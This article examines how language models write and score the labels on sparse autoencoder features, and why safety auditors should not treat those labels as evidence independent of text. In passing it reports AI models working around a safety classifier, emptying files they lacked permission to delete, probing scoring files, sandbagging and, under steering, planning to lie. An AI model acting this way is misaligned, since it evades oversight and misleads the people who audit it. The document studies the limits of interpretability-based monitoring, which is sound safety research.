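# Natural-language labels on sparse autoencoder features as a hidden text channel

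## What feature labels are and why their independence matters

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a language model. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few components, called features, chosen from thousands or millions. A feature starts out as a numbered unit with no meaning attached. Another language model usually then writes its label, a short English phrase such as "secrecy" or "strategic manipulation", after reading snippets of text on which the feature responds strongly.

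Safety audits now use such labels. An auditor sees a feature labelled "concealment" activate while a model works around a restriction, and cites this as evidence about what the model is trying to do. Auditors give this evidence extra weight because it seems to come from inside the model, independently of anything the model wrote. How much extra weight it deserves depends on how much the route from the model's internals to the auditor's conclusion relies on written text and a reader of that text. This route is the text channel. It is hidden only in the sense that people overlook it, and it involves no secret messages.

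### Activations and the two sides of a feature

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, it represents every token as a long list of numbers called activations, written as a vector *x*. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025), an illustrated introduction to the subject, explains that these numbers can't be interpreted one by one because a single position tends to respond to many unrelated things. This may be because the model has more concepts to represent than it has positions, and so stores them as overlapping patterns.

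An SAE tries to pull the patterns apart in two steps:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

The encoder matrix $W_{enc}$ has one row per feature, and $b_{enc}$ has one offset per feature. To compute a feature's activation, the SAE takes the dot product of its row with *x*, adds the offset, and sets any negative result to zero (ReLU). The resulting list of feature activations, *f*, is much longer than *x* and almost all zeros. The decoder matrix $W_{dec}$ has one column per feature. The SAE multiplies each column by that feature's activation, then adds the results and a constant to get $\hat{x}$, a reconstruction of *x*.

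In a hypothetical example, if a feature's row times *x* gives 3 and its offset is −1, the feature fires at 2 and adds twice its decoder column to the reconstruction. If the product is 0.5 on another token, the sum is −0.5, which ReLU sets to zero, so the feature contributes nothing.

A feature's encoder row and offset determine when it fires, and its decoder column is what it adds when it does. Training fits both, but they are different sets of numbers, and a label written from snippets describes only the encoder side. Researchers who steer a model, which means adding a decoder column while it runs to change its behaviour, usually apply the same label to that column. The SAE also does not capture what the model's later layers do with the added direction.

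The training objective does not include what the features mean. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. They minimised the squared difference between *x* and $\hat{x}$ plus a penalty on the total size of the feature activations. The penalty pushes the SAE to use few features at a time, in the hope that each will stand for one thing. They acknowledged that this objective is a proxy and that it is unclear what the true objective would be. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. The reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, and whatever it missed has no feature and therefore no label.

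### Names for millions of units

The three SAEs had about 1, 4 and 34 million features. More typical ones have between 16,384 and 262,144, according to *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of how automatic labelling fails. At one minute a feature, a person would need about seven working weeks to label 16,384 features and about 280 working years to label 34 million. Researchers who inspect features by hand typically manage around a hundred, so language models label the rest. One model (the explainer) writes the label, and another (the scorer) grades it by how well it predicts where the feature fires. Kim and colleagues call this a self-referential loop, because there is no correct label to check either model against.

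Templeton and colleagues found the labels useful mainly as a kind of "variable name". The comparison is apt because a programmer can rename a variable without changing what the program computes, and a bad name misleads only the people reading the code.

In an audit, though, people rely mainly on a feature's name. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), the safety report published with the model, describes a search through training transcripts for features tied to concepts such as deception, reward hacking and distress. In one episode, a "strategic manipulation" feature fired while the model searched a filesystem for files about how its task would be scored. The Institute for Security and Technology's policy analysis, *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, then repeats such labels, listing features related to concealment and strategic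 manipulation alongside things the model actually did, such as escaping a constrained environment.

In February 2026 Anthropic had already used SAE features in the alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, as one of several "practical tools for investigating model behavior". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published that September, puts its analyses of model internals in a chapter on the reliability of the alignment assessment. These analyses are used, at least in part, to check whether the behavioural evidence is reliable, which works only if the two kinds of evidence are not wrong in the same cases.

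### Agreement that comes from the method

Behavioural tests of language models closely resemble one another. The tester supplies text, the model answers in text (including commands), and very often a second language model grades the result. The forum post *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* describes an automated audit of about 2,600 sessions in which one model investigated Claude Opus 4.8 and another scored it. The two models were Mythos Preview and a variant of Opus 4.7, both from the same family as Opus 4.8, and the post raises the concern that agreement between such closely related evaluators may reflect shared assumptions.

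Graders also make errors. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic had a language model grade transcripts for signs of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), and a researcher then reviewed the twenty transcripts or segments that scored above a threshold. Only one showed sandbagging-related behaviour. Most of the others showed some other real behaviour, such as a refusal or a decision not to cheat. In one case, the grader had seen only part of a long transcript and mistook it for an incomplete submission. Because that score came from the grading procedure, a second grader reading the same fragment might well have agreed with the first.

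Psychologists call this problem shared method variance. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) argued that every test is a "trait-method unit", meaning that its scores depend partly on the trait it is meant to measure and partly on the method of measuring. Scores from two tests can therefore agree just because the tests share a method. One of their examples is a 1934 study of schoolchildren, in which sharing a method produced much higher agreement than sharing a trait. Classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with the same classmates' ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with courtesy as measured by a word-association test.

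An invented example gives the arithmetic. Two tests are meant to measure a trait *T*, say a model's tendency to deceive, and both use a common method *M*, say a language model grading transcripts. Put the scores on a standard scale, with variance 1, and let each test load 0.4 on the trait and 0.6 on the method:

$$X_1 = 0.4\,T + 0.6\,M + e_1, \qquad X_2 = 0.4\,T + 0.6\,M + e_2$$

*T* and *M* also have variance 1, and the trait, the method and the two error terms are all uncorrelated. The correlation between the tests is then 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. Researchers in many fields would accept this as respectable agreement, although only 0.16 of it comes from the trait.

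More tests of the same kind do not help much. Averaging a very large number of them removes the error terms and leaves 0.4*T* + 0.6*M*, which correlates at about 0.83 with the method and 0.55 with the trait. The average looks extremely stable but mostly measures the grader.

Using a different method for the second test does help. Suppose the second test keeps the same loadings but its method correlates with the first one at *ρ*. The correlation between the tests becomes 0.16 + 0.36*ρ*. If the methods have nothing in common, *ρ* is zero and the correlation drops to 0.16, all of it from the trait. If *ρ* is 0.5, the correlation is 0.34. Campbell and Fiske likewise argued that independence is a matter of degree, and that validity lies in agreement between methods that differ as much as possible. They also showed why a single correlation is not enough. A correlation of 0.52 fits a strong trait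 and a strong shared method equally well, so a researcher has to measure several traits by several methods and compare all the correlations to tell the two apart.

People have begun to do this with language models, mostly within the text channel. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) proposes holding the trait fixed and varying the prompting, for instance by asking about Bengali idioms in English and then in Bengali. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares models' questionnaire answers with ratings of 2,500 of their responses. For 300 of those responses, the main ratings come from 151 human readers. Using human readers reduces the dependence on machine graders, but they are still reading text that the models wrote.

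### Where text comes back in

Activations seem to offer a needed alternative to reading a model's text. The model computes them before it produces its words, so they may carry information the words leave out. Anthropic also reports that it never used feature activations as a direct training signal for Mythos Preview, so training had not directly shaped the features for an observer. The best cases suggest that activations do carry information missing from the text. In one, a safety classifier stopped Mythos Preview from writing a dangerous permissions setting into a script. The model then wrote a comment planning a workaround, and a cluster of secrecy-related features fired although the text didn't mention concealment.

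The firing itself is a number, and no reader's judgement enters into it. "Secrecy-related" is a reader's judgement. Between the number and the phrase there are at least five places where text can return:

- **The snippets.** The examples behind a label come from a corpus. Templeton and colleagues used text similar to part of the model's pretraining data, with none of the human-and-assistant dialogues on which Anthropic fine-tunes Claude.
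- **The explainer.** A language model reads the snippets and puts a name to what they share. Kim and colleagues note that different explainers bring different linguistic biases and often write contradictory descriptions of the same feature.
- **The scorer.** Another language model checks the label, and it does so by reading more text.
- **The search for features.** An auditor has to find the relevant few among thousands. Templeton and colleagues mostly searched with prompts about the concept they wanted, and had Claude write some of them, for example on the theme of AIs pretending to be good.
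- **The grading of outcomes.** When researchers change a feature's activation to see what happens, someone must decide whether the new output counts as deceptive. In one such experiment on Mythos Preview, a language model judged whether the model was still hunting for credentials.

*ρ* is still less than 1, because a feature can pick up something real that no reader of the transcript would notice, and a sensible label can describe it correctly. But *ρ* is also above 0, and an auditor who treats a label as fully independent evidence is in effect assuming that it is 0.

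The same caution applies to other ways of reading activations. The forum post on Opus 4.8 contrasts two figures from that model's system card. In about 0.1% of training episodes, the model's visible reasoning speculated about satisfying a grader, against the stated intent of the task. In about 0.5%, its activations suggested exploitative awareness of a grader. The activations may reveal more than the text does, but the higher figure includes cases that Anthropic considers benign, and it came from an activation verbalizer, a language model that takes activations as input and describes them in words.

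### Three claims behind one label

Suppose that every step went well and a feature carries the label "deception". A reader can still take the label to mean any of three things:

1. The feature fires on text about deception.
2. The feature fires when the model itself deceives someone.
3. The feature helps to cause the deceiving.

By themselves, top-activating snippets support only the claim about text. Templeton and colleagues found a feature for "biding time" and hiding one's strength whose strongest examples include outmatched armies and people waiting years for revenge. Another feature, for treacherous turns, fires on complaints about platforms that introduce advertising once they are dominant. A model trained on many novels and online arguments would need such features whether or not it ever deceived anyone. Templeton and colleagues also distinguish between knowing about lies, being capable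 of lying, and actually lying.

The claim about conduct needs different evidence. A feature that tracks deceiving has to fire when a model tells a user that all the tests passed when they failed, even though the sentence contains no words about lying. It also has to stay inactive when the model writes a con man's lines for a novelist. Anthropic ran into this second difficulty, and its reviewers' pipeline discarded groups of transcripts in which a feature had fired only because the model was reading about a concept or writing fiction.

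The causal claim concerns the feature's decoder direction and its downstream effects. When Templeton and colleagues forced a secrecy feature to five times its highest observed activation, the model planned in its scratchpad to lie to the user. This shows that the direction can produce the behaviour when amplified this much, but not whether it does so at ordinary strength. A feature that is active during some misconduct may even inhibit it, as a feature representing risk might.

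Published audits do not always distinguish these claims. In one episode, Mythos Preview lacked a tool for deleting files and emptied them instead, and a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" fired. Anthropic described the model as internally representing the restriction it had sidestepped as morally wrong. The same system card is more careful about the blocked permissions setting, concluding that the policy-violation and secrecy features track the circumvention of a check, without showing that the model considered circumvention wrong. The difference is that in the permissions case the auditors had a second reading, from an activation verbalizer, which described the workaround as legitimate. For the emptied files they report only the feature and its label, so the moral conclusion rests on the word "guilt" alone.

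## How a language model writes a feature's label

A word such as "guilt" reaches an auditor at the end of a routine that runs the same way for every feature, whether it fires on confessions or on semicolons. The routine comes from Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, who had GPT-4 describe every neuron of a much smaller model, GPT-2. A neuron is one of the network's built-in units. Like an SAE feature, it gives one number per token, so the method carried over with few changes. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built the version for SAE features that later studies commonly reuse. Its steps are:

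1. Run a large body of text through the model and its SAE.
2. Record how strongly the feature fires on each token.
3. Select passages on which it fires, usually the strongest.
4. Mark the tokens responsible.
5. Give the marked passages to the explainer, with instructions to write a short phrase for what they share.

In their lecture notes *Automated Interpretability*, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report that Bills and colleagues ran 50,000 passages through the model and used the 20 with the highest activations to write each explanation. The explainer's prompt listed one token per line, with its activation beside it. EleutherAI, which released the code for the newer pipeline, keeps the passage as running text and puts double angle brackets around the tokens on which the feature fires. It estimates that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features this way with Llama 3.1 as the explainer costs about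 $1,300, or less than a tenth of a cent per feature, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

An invented example shows what the routine does to wording. Suppose that an SAE has a feature numbered 7,301, and that these are three of its strongest passages, with the firing tokens in bold:

- "**I never** saw any letter," said Edmund, with his hand over the pocket that held it.
- "**No one** has been in here," she told the constable, and nudged the muddy boots under the bed.
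- "**I was** at my sister's all evening," he said. The theatre ticket was still in his coat.

The other seventeen passages are similar, and the explainer writes "deception". The word describes the twenty passages fairly well, but it also covers much that they don't contain, and each step of the routine adds to this mismatch.

### What the corpus contains

Feature 7,301 seems to be about liars in novels partly because somebody ran novels through the model. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how much the choice of text can matter. The version of BERT they used, an early language model from Google, turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers. They treated each position in the list as a neuron and looked up the sentences with the highest values at that position.

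The top sentences for neuron 221 in one model varied with the dataset. On Quora questions, the neuron looked like a detector for song titles, and its top sentences asked what songs by Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears meant. On Wikipedia passages, the top sentences opened with dates and reported events such as a wartime air battle and plans for a football stadium. On novels, they described characters taking something out of a pocket or a briefcase.

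To find out how common this was, the researchers annotated sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction (an arbitrary mixture of all 768 numbers) or a random draw of sentences, and the annotators did not know which. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the random draws. A clear theme in the top examples is therefore weak evidence that the unit behind them has any special role in the model. Across four corpora, a neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

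Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to the geometry of BERT's space, where each corpus occupies its own region and neighbouring sentences within a region are similar. Any direction will reach the edge of a region somewhere, and the sentences at that edge will tend to share a topic. They also found some directions with a more general meaning, along which a given word became steadily more or less frequent. In any single corpus, 23% to 30% of the word-and-neuron pairs they checked showed such a trend, but only 1.9% showed it in all four corpora.

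These results concern neurons and whole-sentence vectors. Researchers train SAEs to get cleaner units, so an SAE feature may well show fewer than 2.5 patterns. The patterns it shows still depend on the corpus. In an SAE with 131,000 features, Paulo and colleagues found that 5% never fired on one corpus, but only 1% never fired on another that was closer to the training data, even though its passages were shorter. Researchers also choose corpora to suit their questions. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) ran the same pipeline on collections covering 15 languages because it studied language-specific features.

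A language model wrote the label for feature 7,301 from passages in novels. If the corpus had consisted of court reports and support tickets instead, the passages that activated the feature most strongly might have been flat, truthful denials. An auditor who later sees the feature activate in a software agent's transcript is applying the label to a kind of text that the language model didn't see when writing it.

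### Only the strongest passages

Bills and colleagues had a practical reason for using the passages that activated a unit most strongly. According to Atkinson and Feucht, strongly activating passages led to better explanations than random ones. A unit that rarely fires will not activate on most random text.

The drawback is that the label describes only the feature's strongest activations. Suppose that feature 7,301 also fires, at about a third of its highest strength, on honest denials, such as a shopkeeper saying he doesn't open on Sundays or a witness truthfully saying she wasn't there. Such cases could make up most of the feature's activity. The explainer never receives these examples, but an auditor still sees the word "deception" when the feature fires at that strength.

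The sentences that activate a neuron most strongly can also be atypical of the corpus. In the Quora corpus, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the most atypical 1% of sentences filled 48% of the top-ten places. One question about a Dr. Dre lyric was a top sentence for 56 neurons. Removing the outliers did not eliminate the shifting patterns, so the two problems are separate.

The passages are short as well. Neuronpedia, a public website where researchers look up features and their labels, has a prompt that tries to replicate the labelling in one of Anthropic's papers. It shows the explainer 24 tokens, about a sentence, around the token where the feature activates most strongly. In a novel, the fact that shows an alibi is false may appear three chapters earlier, so the explainer has to infer the lie from the tone or from knowing the book.

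Some features have no common pattern, but the explainer labels them anyway. Kim and colleagues tested their diagnostic tool with three experts on the same 16,384 features, each labelled by three explainers. Each expert made about a hundred judgements by hand, and a classifier extended them to the remaining features. Each expert's results put between 43% and 47% of the features in a category for mixed examples with no coherent pattern. These shares are rough because the classifier made many errors, but the experts agreed that this was the most common failure.

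### The instructions and the short phrase

The wording of the prompt affects the label. Neuronpedia says one of its methods "forces concise explanations". In May 2025 it changed another method, based on the original OpenAI prompt, to make the explainer briefer and have it leave out openings such as "phrases related to". Some published labels mistakenly include the explainer's scratch work. One on Neuronpedia restates the explainer's rules that the label should be specific, have 3 to 20 words, and not mention "tokens" or "patterns".

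All of this is sensible for a catalogue that people skim, but it removes the words that show the label is about text. Once "phrases related to deception" becomes "deception", the label can refer to a topic, an act or a motive, and a reader looking for motives will read it as a motive.

The usual prompt also requires a single explanation, however varied the evidence. In another piece of scratch work on Neuronpedia, the strongest tokens include "itt", "of", "Q", "Sho" and "Pak". The explainer describes part of its evidence as very diverse, then generates the explanation "beginnings of common phrases, names, or specific grammatical structures", which would fit a large share of English. *NeuronScope* (2026), which presents a system for describing neurons, attributes such vague generalisations to requiring a single description.

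The explainer sometimes adds a word of its own. Given fragments of *To Kill a Mockingbird*, *One Hundred Years of Solitude* and *A Zebra in Lion Country*, an explainer on Neuronpedia moves towards "famous title prefixes". The titles are in the snippets, but "famous" comes from the explainer's training and hardly fits *A Zebra in Lion Country*. For feature 7,301, an explainer trained on a lot of writing about AI safety might likewise use "deception" rather than "alibis". This is a guess about one way such a word could enter a label.

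Brevity then removes the conditions. The table compares some possible labels for feature 7,301 with its twenty passages.

| Wording | What the passages support |
|---|---|
| "characters in novels saying things that the narration contradicts" | All of it |
| "lying" | Spoken lies in fiction, but none outside it |
| "deception" | The same spoken lies, but no forged papers, disguises or misleading silences |
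| "strategic deception" | Lies told on the spot, with no sign of a longer plan |
| "intent to deceive" | The characters' intent, and nothing about the model's |

The first wording has nine words, so a 20-word limit would allow it. The repeated instruction to be concise pushes the model towards a shorter one.

*Language models can explain neurons in language models*, by Bills and colleagues at OpenAI, credits Leo Gao in its list of contributions with having "first noticed explanations were overly broad". In a summary with the same title, OpenAI warns that a neuron's behaviour may be too complex for a short phrase, or may follow a concept for which people have no word, and that the method has "a long way to go" before it can surface behaviours like dishonesty. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) found high error rates even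 among the explanations in which Bills and colleagues had most confidence. They suggested that a formal notation, such as a programming language, might serve better than English.

### Two labels that missed

In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) document two mislabelled features from Neuronpedia. To test a label, they have a language model write text that fits it, then measure whether the feature fires on that text.

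One feature in Google's model Gemma 2 9B responds to the programming language Dart, but its label was "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". A sentence about placing a button in an HTML template fitted the label but gave an activation of zero. A sentence that named parts of Dart's libraries gave 135.5, well above 80.6, the highest value in Neuronpedia's records.

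The other feature is in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and GPT-5 had labelled it "third-person singular present-tense verbs ending in '-s.'" The activation was again zero on a sentence with several such verbs, about an analyst who checks the figures and signs the report. Invented film titles containing the word "Hates" produced an activation of 12.4, about four times the recorded maximum of 3.0.

Both labels are too broad. Dart code is programming, and "hates" is a third-person verb ending in "-s", so the old labels fit what the features respond to. Strong examples alone can't rule out an over-broad label, because every example of the narrow pattern also fits the broad one. Ruling it out requires passages that fit the broad label but not the narrow one, such as the sentence about the analyst. For feature 7,301, these would be deceptions that involve no speech and no fiction.

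The corrected labels also contain extra details. The new label for the "Hates" feature mentions "provocative or humorous themes", but the test sentence had absurd titles and a character laughing at them, so it can't show whether the humour matters. A dull title with "Hates" in it would have been more informative. He and colleagues chose these two cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how often such errors occur.

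### When the explainer changes

He and colleagues also compared labels that different language models wrote for the same features. They scored each label by how reliably text written from it activated the feature. In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Neuronpedia's default labels, written by the small model GPT-4o mini, scored 21 out of 100, while those by Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 40 and those by GPT-5 scored 39. In a layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the scores were 34, 56 and 54, in the same order.

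A second comparison looked at pairs of features that point in very different directions. The default labels were very similar for about 16% of these pairs, compared with 7% for Claude's labels. A feature's label can therefore depend heavily on which model wrote it.

Human readers vary too. The six annotators in the BERT study averaged from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns per direction, and Bolukbasi and colleagues suspected that the annotators had imagined some of them.

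A feature's label can vary even within a single study. In *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), Tatsat and Shater, two analysts at Barclays, use SAE features to monitor when AI agents call external tools. They label one feature "legal and formal language" in their table for whether a tool is needed and "legal / formal policy language" in their table for risk. The difference is harmless there, but an auditor looking for broken rules might read significance into the word "policy". They check that each label matches the passages that activate the feature most strongly, but a label that is too broad will pass because it was written from those same passages. They call their labels "brief interpretability anchors" and do not treat them as definitive names.

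None of these comparisons separates out words that attribute a motive or pass a moral judgement. He and colleagues measured fit to activations, and their published cases concern code, grammar, ships and film titles. Kim and colleagues sorted failures by whether the labels had missed a surface pattern or a context, and had no category for labels that add an intention. So these studies don't establish how often an explainer writes "deception" where "false statement" would be enough, or whether another explainer would use a milder word for the same feature. Researchers could measure this fairly easily by giving several explainers the passages for a few hundred goal-relevant features, then having people mark every word in the labels that the passages don't support.

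### Better evidence for the explainer

The easiest remedy is to show the explainer passages from more of the feature's activation range. For one of their three explainers, Kim and colleagues divided each feature's activating passages into four bands by strength and took five passages from each. For feature 7,301, such a sample would include the passages about the shopkeeper and the witness as well as those about liars. It is unclear from their trial how much this improves labels, because the other two explainers were different models and also had different inputs.

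Including passages that don't activate the feature should help with the errors that He and colleagues found. OpenAI reported an early version of this in 2023. Explanation scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanation based on the neuron's activations on them.

For features with several unrelated triggers, frameworks such as PRISM produce more than one description. A feature that fires on alibis in novels and on customs declarations would have two labels, whereas a single label might be "statements that conceal". *NeuronScope* also revises its descriptions repeatedly based on activations. Several descriptions are harder to quote in a report than one word, but this may help in an audit.

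*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) turns the procedure into a series of experiments. An explainer reads the top ten passages and proposes four hypotheses. A language model writes new text to test each one, the researchers' software measures the feature's activation on that text, and a model then accepts, rejects or refines the hypothesis. This repeats until every hypothesis has been accepted or rejected, or the process reaches its turn limit. A final step combines the accepted hypotheses.

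One feature in the model Qwen3-4B was labeled as English negative contractions with "n't". It did not fire on "won't" or "don't" in the tests, so the new label covered only "can't". Another feature, in Gemma 2 2B, concerned locks in program code. Its original label did not exclude other kinds of lock, but the feature stayed at its baseline on a sentence about turning the lock on a door.

Han and colleagues compared their labels with Neuronpedia's on ten features from each of four layers in three models. Averaged over the twelve layers, the score for writing text that makes the feature fire was 0.59 with their labels and 0.30 with Neuronpedia's. The score for predicting activations on text the explainer had not seen was 0.71, compared with 0.64. Both methods used GPT-5 and the same top passages, so the gains come from SAGE's testing. The gain is larger on the first task because SAGE also writes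 text and checks whether the feature fires when it produces a label. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports that choices in the pipeline account for most of the variation in such scores, so they should be interpreted with care.

A system proposed by He and colleagues builds the same feedback into training. They fine-tune an explainer to read a feature's decoder direction and write a label. The explainer then writes several candidate labels for each new feature, and training favours the labels that lead to text on which the feature fires most strongly over plausible ones that do worse. One feature's label began as "references to naval ships and their specifications", and text written from it never made the feature fire. After two rounds, the label specified the building, commissioning, cancellation and fate of ships, particularly those for the Royal Navy, and text written from it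 made the feature fire every time.

Across the six layers tested, the trained explainer beat the best other method by 3 to 9 points out of 100. Replacing GPT-4o mini with a stronger explainer gave a larger gain. The trained explainer's training began with Neuronpedia's default labels as the correct answers, so its labels may still share some of their wording patterns.

In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) also use a model that writes labels directly from decoder directions, so labelling a new feature does not require choosing top passages. The model works on features it did not see in training and, with a small adapter, on features from other models. Reversing a direction shifted the meaning of the description accordingly. A language model still composes the label, using the vocabulary it learned in training.

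As a precaution, auditors can read the passages before the label, which requires no new software. In the trial by Kim and colleagues, one expert read a summary of the labels first, then looked for that wording in the examples. For one feature, the summary was "missing". He found few matches and marked the labels as faulty, but reversed his verdict when he noticed paraphrases such as "citation omitted". He reversed two more verdicts in the same way. The two experts who looked at the examples first showed no such effect.

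These methods would probably replace feature 7,301's label, "deception", with something narrower, because the feature would not fire on a test passage with a forged signature and would fire weakly on an honest alibi. They are less useful for choosing between "lying" and "saying things that the narration contradicts". If a model writes the same test sentences from both phrases, the activations will also be the same, so the explainer still chooses the wording.

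## What a label's score measures

After the explainer writes a label such as "deception", the scorer uses it to predict where the feature fires in a set of test passages, and the pipeline turns the hits and misses into a score. The meaning of that score depends on the test passages and on how well predictions made without that label would have done on them. Neuronpedia shows such scores on its feature pages, where a visitor could easily misread 0.9 as meaning that the label is 90% right.

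### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Bills and colleagues introduced simulation together with the labelling routine. The scorer reads the label and a passage, and predicts how strongly the feature fires on each token. The score is the correlation between the true activations *a* and the predicted ones *â*, over all tokens in all the test passages:

$$r = \frac{\sum (a-\bar{a})(\hat{a}-\bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum (a-\bar{a})^2\,\sum (\hat{a}-\bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

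Edmund's denial, one of the invented passages for feature 7,301, can serve as a test item. The numbers are also invented.

| | I | never | saw | any | letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 6 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted from "deception" | 2 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The scorer expected the feature to fire on the verb and on the hidden letter as well, so the correlation is only 0.46.

Simulation is expensive because it needs a prediction for every token. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo and colleagues proposed tests that cost at most a fifth as much and need only a yes-or-no answer. In detection, the scorer reads an unmarked passage and answers whether the feature fires anywhere in it. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the scorer answers whether they fit the label. The right answer is yes when "I never" is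 marked in Edmund's passage, and no when "simmer the" is marked in a recipe on which the feature doesn't fire.

A common way to score the answers is balanced accuracy:

$$\mathrm{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{share of firing passages answered yes} + \text{share of silent passages answered no}\right)$$

Suppose a test has 20 firing passages and 5 silent ones. A scorer that accepts 16 of the 20 and rejects 4 of the 5 has a balanced accuracy of ½(0.8 + 0.8) = 0.8. A scorer that accepts every passage is right 20 times out of 25, but its balanced accuracy is 0.5, the same as guessing. Some studies instead report the AUROC, which is the probability that the scorer rates a random firing passage above a random silent one. Guessing also gives an AUROC of 0.5.

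### What a high score supports

A high score is evidence that the label helps a reader pick out texts on which the feature fires. Paulo and colleagues call such scores "correlational". They also had people rate how well 81 labels fitted a total of about 700 passages. The ratings correlated at 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection. The agreement is decent, but the raters were judging whether a phrase fitted a text, which has no bearing on the model's goals.

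A score also doesn't help to choose between wordings that fit the same passages. "Deception", "intent to deceive" and "characters in novels saying things that the narration contradicts" all lead to a yes on Edmund's passage and a no on the recipe.

Pipelines usually pick the silent passages at random, which makes them easy to reject. A passage about a forged signature would show that "deception" is too broad, but a handful of random passages will rarely include one. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of silent passages needs more work. They also found that labels written from only the strongest passages rejected silent text well but missed many weaker activations. A test made up of strong passages would hide this problem because it would leave out passages like the one about the honest shopkeeper, which activates feature 7,301 at a third of its strength.

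Scores also look better than they are because features fire so rarely. An SAE feature typically fires on less than 0.01% of contexts. Suppose a feature fires on 100 passages in a million, and a scorer using its label correctly classifies 90% of the firing passages and 90% of the silent ones. Its balanced accuracy is 0.9. But over the million passages, it would predict firing for 90 firing passages and 99,990 silent ones, so the feature would fire on fewer than one in a thousand of the passages that seem to fit its label. If a "deception" feature stays silent throughout a transcript, an auditor can't conclude from a score of 0.9 that the transcript contains no deception.

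### A rule that never reads the label

In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) tested how much of a label's score a program could get without reading the label, using fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia stores for an SAE on GPT-2 small. The sample had 500 random features and 1,001 runs, nearly all scored by Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B.

Each run has 20 firing passages and 5 silent ones. Neuronpedia cuts the firing passages to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so that activation falls on the ninth token in 91.3% of cases. The marks nearly always include the ninth token on a firing passage but almost never on a silent one, where the software places them by a fixed random procedure.

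Chen's rule answers yes whenever the ninth token has a mark. It uses neither the label nor the words of the passage, and its balanced accuracy is 0.979. The language models, which were given both, averaged 0.838. Another rule, which only counts the marks, scores 0.969 because silent passages average 3.6 marks and firing ones 1.9.

The 0.979 is somewhat uncertain because Neuronpedia did not store the marks. Chen rebuilt them from the pipeline's code and had to infer which version Neuronpedia had used. If the marks on silent passages fall at random positions instead, the ninth-token rule's score drops to 0.880, and the rule beats the language models on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which could be chance. The counting rule's score is unaffected because it does not depend on where the marks fall.

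EleutherAI's current code allows a similar shortcut. It puts a mark at the same position in every silent passage, and a rule that checks this position scores 0.978. OpenAI's simulation data from 2023 allows another, because each neuron's five strongest passages come first in the file. Predicting activity throughout those five and nowhere else scores 0.227, while GPT-4's simulation scored 0.160. Chen found this rule after looking at the data, and GPT-4 was not given the order of the passages, so it could not have used the shortcut.

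The language models may not have used the ninth-token shortcut either. On the first 50 features in the SAE, Chen found, for each of three scorers, 16 items that the ninth-token rule gets wrong. In 11 of these the feature fires but the ninth token has no mark, and each scorer correctly accepted 9 or 10. In the other 5 the feature does not fire, and the scorers rejected them all. Sixteen items are too few to settle whether the scorers followed the mark. Their accuracy tended to be higher on features where counting marks also worked well. They may have used the count, or those features may fire more sharply.

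Chen then built test passages without the position cue, cutting 64-token windows from web text so that the strongest activation could fall anywhere in the window. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. Over 49 features, its simulated activations correlated with the true ones at 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with shuffled labels. The best rule based on one position for all features scored 0.015. An open model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 0.194 with real labels and 0.019 with shuffled ones. The labels therefore do help predict where these features fire.

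Jev had averaged 0.478 on Neuronpedia's centred snippets. Part of the drop to 0.331 on the new windows may come from losing the cue, but those windows are also longer and include a different share of silent text. The features ranked in a fairly similar order on both sets, with a rank correlation of 0.73, so Chen does not claim that published rankings are wrong. In a further experiment, a small scorer trained on the snippets without any labels reached 83% of the score of the same model trained with labels, so much of that score can be achieved from the snippets alone.

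### The same feature, scored again

An auditor who quotes one feature needs its score to hold up when someone repeats the test. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben and colleagues checked this on SAEs for two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They changed one part of the pipeline at a time and kept Gemini Flash as the scorer. To measure stability they used the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

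$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between features}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between features}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within a feature}}}$$

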